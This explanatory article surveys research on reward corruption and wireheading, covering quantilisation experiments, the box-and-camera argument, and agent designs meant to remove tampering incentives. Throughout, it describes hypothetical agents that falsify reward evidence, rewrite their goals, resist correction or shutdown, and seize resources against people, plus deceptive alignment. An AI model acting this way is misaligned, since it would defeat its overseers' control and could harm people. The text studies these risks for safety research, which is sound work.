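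Suppose there are two states and at most one is corrupt. If the agent gets the same report from both, that the shower is worth 0 and the kitchen 1, the report must be true, since a false one would require both states to be corrupt. In general, the agent can learn the true reward of a state if it can observe that reward from a state known to be safe, or from more than twice as many states as can be corrupt. In the second case, a majority vote gives the right answer. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of the problems of agents that are part of the world they reason about, concluded from this work that the design of the feedback loop makes "an enormous difference".

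### Choosing at random among good options

The other remedy, quantilisation, needs no extra data. Everitt and colleagues took the idea from Jessica Taylor. A quantilising agent explores every state, picks one at random from those whose observed reward is above some threshold, and stays there even if another state has a higher observed reward.

Suppose there are 1,000 states, one of them corrupt, and the agent sets its threshold at about 0.97. If high rewards are common enough, at least about 32 states qualify. The chance of picking the corrupt one is at most about 3%, and any other choice yields a reward of at least 0.97. The agent's average loss is therefore at most about 0.06 per step. Under the same conditions, the agents that pick a single best state can lose nearly all the available reward.

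Everitt and colleagues tested the idea on a grid of 25 tiles. One, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9. One corrupt tile displayed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0, and empty tiles had a reward of 0.1. They compared the quantilising agent with two versions of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience. The plain version took the action with the highest estimate, except on one step in ten, when it acted at random. The softmax version chose every action at random but favoured those with higher estimates. They ran each agent 100 times, for a million steps each time. The table gives the average observed reward, then the average true reward.

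| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Q-learning | 0.923 / 0.009 | 0.921 / 0.031 | 0.924 / 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.671 / 0.035 | 0.671 / 0.074 | 0.657 / 0.111 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.2 | 0.838 / 0.378 | 0.934 / 0.594 | 0.918 / 0.738 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.5 | 0.943 / 0.133 | 0.931 / 0.621 | 0.926 / 0.666 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.8 | 0.979 / 0.049 | 0.944 / 0.504 | 0.915 / 0.765 |

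Q-learning found the corrupt tile and stayed there. Its observed reward was about as high as the quantilising agent's. Randomness alone doesn't keep an agent away from the corrupt tile, since a softmax agent keeps drifting back to it by favouring the highest estimate at every step.

The quantilising agent did much better on average, but its results varied widely from run to run because it sometimes picked the corrupt tile and stayed there. If it chose among the goal and corrupt tiles with equal probability, its expected true reward would be 0.45, 0.60 and 0.72 with one, two and four goal tiles. The results with two and four goal tiles are close to these values, but with one goal tile the agent earned less, and only 0.049 at a threshold of 0.8.

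The theoretical guarantee depends on strong assumptions. Few states can be corrupt, many must be good, and the agent must be able to visit every state and stay in the one it picks. Even the grid violates the requirement for many good states, because most of its tiles are worth only 0.1. Another version covers agents that have to keep moving, but its guarantee is often weak, and Everitt and colleagues describe it as unsuitable for practical use.

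Two other assumptions matter more for wireheading: the agent always knows which state it is in, and the pattern of corruption never changes. An agent with a delusion box could falsify its view of the world as well as its reward, and could change the corruption over time. Everitt and colleagues did not resolve either case.

### The box and the camera

The 2017 theorems show that an agent may be unable to tell which rewards are corrupt. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argued in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably respond to this uncertainty by tampering with its reward.

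Their main example is a magic box that displays a number showing how well the world is going. A camera points at the box, and the agent's reward is the number the camera records. The designers want the agent to improve the world and so raise the number on the box.

The argument's first premise is that an advanced agent can think of possible goals at least as well as a person can. It will therefore consider that its reward might depend on either the number on the box or the number the camera sees. So far the two numbers have always been the same, so all its experience fits both ideas.

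The next premise is that the agent handles uncertainty rationally and runs an experiment when the information is worth the effort. For example, it could write a 1 on paper and hold it in front of the camera. If the box shows 0.4 and only the box matters, the reward stays at 0.4 and the agent has wasted a little effort. If the camera matters, the reward jumps to 1. The argument therefore also assumes that the test takes little effort whichever idea is true.

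The argument also assumes that the agent has no strong built-in preference for the idea that the box matters. If that preference were strong enough, the agent might never consider the test worth running.

If the agent does run the test, it will remember a reward that matched the paper and differed from the box, as the researchers explain in The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*. This disproves the idea that rewards match the box, so the agent tries to maximise the number that the camera sees. No experiment could have disproved the idea that rewards match what the camera sees, because every reward reaches the agent through the camera.

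Two more premises lead from tampering to catastrophe. One is that an agent with enough ways to act can probably take control of its reward, unless some theoretical argument rules this out. The other is that an advanced agent will beat less capable opponents in any contest it can win. Once the agent controls the camera, people are a threat because they might take the paper away, and more energy and equipment would always make its position slightly safer. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes how the agent then outcompetes people for energy and leaves them none for growing food.

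### Do trained systems seek reward?

The best-known objection is AI safety researcher Alex Turner's argument that "reward is not the optimization target" of a trained system. During training, an algorithm uses rewards to adjust a neural network so that successful behaviour becomes more likely. The network may learn to pursue wins at chess, or form a habit of playing good moves, without ever representing reward as something to obtain. If it never tampered with its reward during training, the algorithm never reinforced tampering. Turner's objection is to the 2022 argument's starting assumption that the agent has inferred a goal from its rewards and plans to achieve it.

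*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an AI whose trainers watch it closely may get no chance to tamper during training, but could later work out how the reward mechanism operates. A computer stores each reward in memory, whether it comes from human feedback or from a program that scores behaviour. The AI could infer that this mechanism produced its past rewards and that changing the stored number would bring far more. This explains how an agent could seek a kind of reward it had never experienced, but it doesn't show that training produces an agent that cares about the number.

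In 2026 Cole Wyeth, one of Hutter's recent co-authors, granted that current systems don't receive rewards throughout their operation, as AIXI does, but argued that developers want systems that keep learning on long jobs. These systems would probably get rewards many times during a single task. A competent system could learn to detect how well it was doing, or developers might tell it. Training would then favour systems that pursue reward across a very wide range of tasks.

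A system might still have learned to pursue a proxy for reward that later stops matching it, perhaps when the date changes or someone gives the system a strange instruction. Wyeth takes this possibility less seriously after discussions with Cohen. He asks why a network that generalises well enough to stay competent in new circumstances would have a goal that fails to generalise.

The comparison isn't fully convincing. A false belief about the world makes the system fail at its tasks, but if a stand-in goal stops matching reward, the system doesn't fail by its own standards and can remain just as competent. Wyeth remains unsure, and admits that reinforcement learning produces behaviour without revealing any explicit plan behind it. Even if Turner is right, that wouldn't make such systems safe, because a system that pursued a stand-in might leave its sensors alone and still work towards something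 nobody wanted.

Another objection is that reward is a signal of what people want, and that an intelligent agent would understand this. This challenges the premise that the agent has no strong preference for the box over the camera. *Embedded Agency* describes the hope that AIXI's programmers could press a button whenever they like what it does, and AIXI would work out what they want. But AIXI maximises the reward signal, and it gets more reward by taking control of the button than by pleasing the programmers.

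An agent that treated the button only as evidence would be different, but the 2017 theorem shows that even this agent can fail if it cannot tell which evidence is corrupt. Wyeth adds that people have no special place among the programs that AIXI considers, so it is unclear how to direct such an agent towards what a person wants. The objection therefore holds only if the agent's design gives it the right preference or independent evidence like that in decoupled learning, since intelligence alone provides neither.

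### What a wireheading agent would do next

In "ASI Safety via AIXI", a November 2024 lecture on artificial superintelligence, Hutter suggested that an agent would go on protecting itself and gathering resources even after it started wireheading, or seizing control of its reward. If he is right, such an agent may not be harmless, even if it has lost interest in everything but its reward. Hutter wrote that rigorous mathematics backed all the claims in the talk, but he offered this idea only as a conjecture for ambitious doctoral students to prove or disprove.

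Ring and Orseau had argued for part of this in 2011. They put the agent's own program inside the world, where something could overwrite it. In their example, the only possible replacement is a simpleton that makes the delusion box output zero forever. The original agent gets a reward of 1 at every step as long as its program remains intact, so maximising reward and surviving are the same task. The argument covers only this special case and assumes that the agent already knows how its world works.

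A simple calculation suggests why resources would matter to an agent that has tampered with its reward. Suppose the agent now gets the maximum reward of 1 at every step, but there is a 1% chance at each step that someone switches it off permanently. It can expect about 100 steps of reward. If extra guards or a spare power supply halve the risk, it can expect about 200. Since the reward per step can't go any higher, the agent can gain more only by making the reward last longer.

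The agent might instead simplify itself until it needed almost no energy to keep the reward coming, and take no further interest in the world. But it would still lose all future reward if someone unplugged it, so it would have reason to secure its power supply before simplifying itself. An agent that cared only about reward in the next few steps would have much less to gain from any of this.

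## Agent designs meant to remove the incentive to tamper

A capable enough agent may find a way around most defences of its reward signal, such as isolation or encryption. Hutter and his co-authors have mostly tried instead to design agents that gain nothing by tampering. They proved a theorem for most of these designs, but each theorem relies on an assumption that would be hard to guarantee in a real system.

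### Reward as evidence

In value reinforcement learning, the agent assumes that a true utility function assigns a value to every state of the world, and it treats each reward as evidence about that function. Everitt and Hutter found that this change alone does not remove the incentive to tamper, because an agent that is free to choose its evidence behaves exactly like an ordinary reward maximiser.

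Suppose a chess agent isn't sure whether it is meant to win. It gives a probability of 2/3 to a utility function that assigns −1 to a lost game, and 1/3 to one that assigns 1. Both assign 0 to a neutral position. Losing has an expected utility of −1/3, so the agent should avoid it. But if it loses and also tampers with its sensor so that it shows a reward of 1, only the second function fits the evidence. The agent would then be certain that losing was the aim, and would value the result at 1. It therefore plans to lose and falsify the evidence.

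Everitt and Hutter's remedy bars actions that would bias the evidence. The agent can predict the reward in any state from what it knows about its sensor, or from its beliefs about the true utility function. It may take an action only if the two predictions agree in every state the action could lead to. Suppose the possible rewards are −1, 0 and 1, and the agent has no idea which positions are good, so its beliefs about utility give each reward a probability of 1/3. If it alters the sensor to report a win every time, its knowledge of the sensor makes a reward of 1 certain. The predictions disagree, so the rule excludes the alteration without the designers having to list the ways a sensor could be altered.

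Under this rule, Everitt and Hutter proved, the observed reward drops out of the agent's plans. The value of an action *a* becomes

$$V(a)=\sum_{s,u}B(s\mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s)$$

where *B* is the probability that the action leads to state *s*, and *C* is the agent's present belief that *u* is the true utility function. The agent still learns from the rewards it gets, but it can't plan to learn something convenient. In their comparison, seeing milk in the fridge is evidence of milk, but deciding to look is not. An agent that falsifies its evidence decides to look while holding a picture of milk in front of its eyes.

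They also tried the rule in a toy world of 20 states. The ordinary agent always went to a state where a faulty sensor displayed the maximum reward. The constrained agent kept to the permitted actions, and under most settings these led only to states with an intact sensor.

The design depends on the two predictions agreeing whenever the sensor is intact. If they differ even slightly, a strict version of the rule would bar honest actions too. Everitt and Hutter left open how to ensure agreement in general. They suggested finding a few situations in which the sensor is certainly intact, and deriving the beliefs about utility from the rewards predicted there. Two situations were enough in the toy world, which had seven possible rewards and ten candidate utility functions, but the range of things people might want is far larger. The theorem also covers only a single action followed by a single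 reward.

### Judging the future by present goals

An agent that can't gain from false evidence might still rewrite its own goal. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical chess agent that plays through a text interface. Because of a bug in the interface, a certain command replaces the agent's goal with one that gives every outcome the maximum value of 1.

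Suppose the agent would win 60% of its games with its present goal, and 10% if it no longer cared about winning. If it judges each future moment by the goal it will have then, it expects a score of 1 after the change and 0.6 without it, so it enters the command that changes its goal. If it judges by its present goal and foresees how it would play afterwards, it expects 0.1 with the change and 0.6 without it, so it leaves the goal alone. An agent might also use its present goal but wrongly assume that it will play as before even after changing itself. It then expects 0.6 either way, so it might damage its own program out of indifference.

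In 2016, Everitt and colleagues proved that a far-sighted agent makes only harmless changes to itself. Bill Hibbard had already argued in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that an agent would not choose to modify its utility function, but he assumed that it modifies itself only for a definite gain. The 2016 theorem also covers agents that break ties arbitrarily, though it assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do. It protects only the goal, so the chess agent could still tamper with the program that reports the score.

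If the designers got the goal wrong, the same foresight will lead the agent to resist correction, because a corrected agent would do worse at the current goal. It may also switch off its own learning or exploration for the same reason.

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) looked for designs without this drawback. They divided reward tampering into two kinds. In *reward function tampering*, the agent changes the program that computes its reward, or the feedback people use to update that program. In *input tampering*, the agent leaves the program alone but feeds it false information. A self-driving car would do this if it exploited a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to have reached its destination.

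The analysis uses diagrams of causes and effects. An agent can have an incentive to influence something only if a chain of causes runs from its actions, through that thing, to the rewards it is maximising, so a design that breaks every such chain removes the incentive. The diagrams can prove that an incentive is absent, but not that one is present.

They illustrate the designs with a small grid on which the agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward program at first rewards rocks. A user corrects the program if the agent passes by, and the agent can also change the program's settings itself by stepping on certain tiles.

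| Agent | What it does about the reward program | What it collects |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises whatever reward it will observe | Changes the settings to reward everything | Rocks and diamonds |
| Uses its present reward program and plans for later changes | Avoids the user and the tiles | Rocks |
| Uses its present reward program and ignores later changes | Neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles | Diamonds |
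| Tries to learn the intended reward | Visits the user early, if it trusts the user | Diamonds |
| Works out what the user would have chosen if the agent had behaved in a fixed, safe way | Follows the predicted choice | Diamonds |

The agent that ignores later changes is essentially the indifferent chess agent from 2016. Indifference was a flaw there because the agent might damage itself, but here it lets people correct the agent. Whether indifference is the better choice depends on whether accidents or the designers' mistakes are the greater danger. An indifferent agent also has no reason to seek correction, so indifference falls short of cooperation.

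An agent that tries to learn the intended reward seeks correction, but it may do so by bad means. Everitt and colleagues mention that it might forcefully interrogate the user. The agent also relies on its designers' account of how people's feedback relates to their wishes, which it can't check because it never observes the intended reward.

The results for the reward program assume that the program affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people could read the program, the agent might have an incentive to change it in order to look more cooperative.

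To deal with input tampering, Everitt and colleagues return to Hibbard's approach and compute the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world, not from its raw observations. In one version of the grid, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera. It would still believe that the real diamonds were elsewhere, so the pictures would earn it no reward. This works only if the reward program reads the agent's beliefs correctly. Even then, the design can't help if the program measures the wrong thing, as the score did in the boat race.

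### A sealed room and a pessimist

Another approach lets the agent keep maximising observed reward but limits what it could gain from power. In a design by Cohen and colleagues, the agent is in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its text and enters its rewards. The agent maximises only the rewards in the current episode. If the operator tries to leave, the episode ends before the door opens, and the remaining steps earn no reward. Power over the outside world would therefore come too late to increase the agent's reward.

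In some episodes a second person, the mentor, chooses the agent's actions. This happens less often as the agent has less to learn. Cohen and colleagues proved that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

The sealed room works only if the agent also believes that outside events can't affect its rewards. As with the box and the camera, the agent's experience is consistent with its reward being either the number the operator enters or the number in the computer's memory. An agent that believed it was the number in memory might trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that would later change that number.

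Cohen and colleagues therefore give less prior weight to any model that needs extra memory to predict what happens during an episode, much as the universal prior gives less weight to longer programs. This penalizes models in which outside events affect the reward, because they have to keep track of those events, whereas a model of the room alone can treat the outside world as unchanging until the episode ends.

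With a harsh enough penalty, the agent will very probably settle eventually on models that give it no reason to interfere outside the room. The proof assumes that every sufficiently accurate dangerous model needs more memory than the true model. As evidence, Cohen and colleagues report that the better agents on a public leaderboard used more memory in larger environments. This is weak support because it doesn't compare dangerous and harmless models of the same room. The theorem also gives no time limit within which the agent becomes safe.

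Inside the room, the agent still has a reason to give convincing answers whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues consider this tolerable, because people could discover the errors and adjust the system without risking a catastrophe.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a pessimistic agent that does not need a sealed room. The agent selects models of the world, starting with those it considers most probable, until their combined probability reaches a set threshold. It picks the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models.

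Suppose an agent assigns three models probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. A risky act is worth 0.9 under the first model, 0.8 under the second and 0 under the third, while a safe act is worth 0.4 under all three. An agent that averages over the models, as AIXI does, values the risky act at 0.78 and takes it. A pessimistic agent that must cover 95% of its belief keeps all three models and uses the lowest value for each act, so it values the risky act at 0 and chooses the safe one. If it had to cover only 85%, it would drop the third model and take the risky act.

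Such an agent would explore very little, so it hands a decision to a mentor when the mentor seems likely to get much more reward than the agent's own worst case, or when that worst case is zero. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of asking for help falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor tosses a coin to choose between two actions, and one gives twice the reward of the other, the agent learns to favour the better one.

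Their main safety result is that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before. For each such event, the proof uses a model that matches the real world until the event happens and then gives zero reward for ever. No experience before the event can count against this model, so a pessimistic enough agent keeps considering it and gives any plan that causes the event a value of zero. The dogmatic prior held AIXI to its habit in much the same way, but here a mentor can show the agent a better way to act.

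In the magic box example, this means the agent probably won't hold a piece of paper in front of the camera if nobody has ever done so, even if the designers never thought of the trick. But the theorem applies equally to welcome events, so the agent probably won't produce the first cure for a disease either.

The agent may have to be extremely pessimistic. The probability of failure is at most the share of belief that the agent may ignore, divided by the starting weight of the zero-reward model. If that weight is one in a million, keeping the risk below 1% means ignoring no more than a hundred-millionth of the agent's belief. A long period in which only the mentor acts would help by raising the weight of accurate models. The result also requires the true world to be among the agent's models, and the event to be simple enough for those models to detect. Cohen and Hutter have no practical algorithm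 for a powerful agent of this kind.

### Rewards below zero

Whether an agent seeks or avoids being switched off can depend on where zero lies on its reward scale. Some of the programs in AIXI's mixture stop producing output, so its probabilities for all the possible next observations may add up to, say, 0.97. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Martin, Everitt and Hutter interpret the missing 0.03 as the probability that the agent dies, meaning that it makes no more observations and takes no more actions. A dead agent collects no further reward, so death implicitly has a value of zero.

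An agent that knows its environment and receives rewards between 0 and 1 will avoid certain death whenever it can expect some reward by going on. If every reward is lowered by 1, a future of ten steps at 0.8 becomes ten steps at −0.2, with a total of −2, and the agent prefers to die at once. In ordinary reinforcement learning, such a shift doesn't change which plan is best.

Negative rewards might therefore produce an agent that doesn't resist shutdown. But the agent would do little work if it could shut itself down, and if it couldn't, it might cause trouble to get people to switch it off.

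Unlike the agent in these theorems, AIXI has to learn how dangerous its world is. Martin and colleagues proved that it becomes ever more confident of surviving, whatever the true risk, because each step it survives counts against the programs that predicted its death. It may still believe that actions it hasn't taken would be fatal.

Wyeth and Hutter write in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that they know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches a real chance of death. A program that stops producing output may be a poor model of a world that carries on. They offer another reading, in which the missing probability represents ignorance, so the agent considers every way of filling it in and can plan for the worst. If the lowest possible reward is zero, the worst case is zero reward forever, and an agent that plans for it values its plans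 exactly as it would if the missing probability meant death.

With other reward scales, the two readings can lead to different choices. In one of their examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1, while a risky one gives 2 but has a one-in-two chance of ending the interaction. The first step's reward is weighted by one half, and each later step has half the weight of the one before. Always playing safe has a value of 1. If the gap means death, always taking the risk has a value of 2/3, so the agent plays safe. If the gap means ignorance and every step's reward is at least 1, always taking the risk has a value of 4/3, so the agent takes it.

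The preference for ending under negative rewards is just as fragile. If the agent fills the gap with the lowest reward forever, it has an incentive to avoid the gap. Wyeth and Hutter concede, however, that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst.

Their paper also extends AIXI from rewards to a wide class of utility functions. This gives designs like value reinforcement learning a more general mathematical setting, but someone still has to supply the utility function.

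### Staying close to a trusted person

Developers of language models already use a simpler restraint. After pretraining, they train a model further with reinforcement learning and penalise it for moving too far from the original text predictor. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, say that all the leading language models of the time were trained this way. They argue that the penalty becomes unreliable for an advanced agent when the predictor is a Bayesian model of the person it imitates.

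The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another. If the agent is certain to take an action that the predictor gives a probability *p*, the penalty for that step is log₂(1/*p*) bits. If a trusted person would never take some harmful action, the penalty for taking it would be infinite when measured against the person's real behaviour. But a predictor that learns from limited data can't rule the action out. If it gives the action a probability of one in a thousand, the penalty is only about 10 bits, and a large enough reward will outweigh it.

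The predictor is least certain in unfamiliar situations, where it has little evidence of what the person would do. According to a LessWrong summary of the paper, the predictor allows unlikely actions in uncertain settings, and the reinforcement learner exploits them. More training doesn't necessarily help, because a more capable agent is better at finding such settings. Besides making the theoretical argument, Cohen and colleagues ran an experiment with a language model to test whether the problem matters in practice.

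One proposal replaces the rule "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". The new rule relies on an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain what the person it imitates would do, whereas an ordinary predictor would give some probability to a harmful action. The proposal is theoretical, and it needs a person who is available to answer.

Imitation without reinforcement learning may be much safer. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) argues that even an advanced system trained only to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction. The paper mainly answers six arguments to the contrary, most of which involve a subroutine within the imitator that pursues its own goals. The best known is the deceptive alignment argument of Hubinger and colleagues, in which a system behaves well during training because it has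 worked out that this serves some other goal.

The two 2025 papers are compatible. If a predictor gives a harmful action a probability of one in a thousand, a system that only imitates will take it in about one in a thousand such situations, but a reinforcement learner that gets more reward from the action can take it every time.

An imitator is only as safe as the people it copies, though. Hardly anyone has held the kind of power an advanced AI might acquire, so there is little evidence of how a typical person, or a faithful imitator of one, would use it. Limiting what the imitator can control would still matter even if Cohen and Hutter are right about all six arguments.
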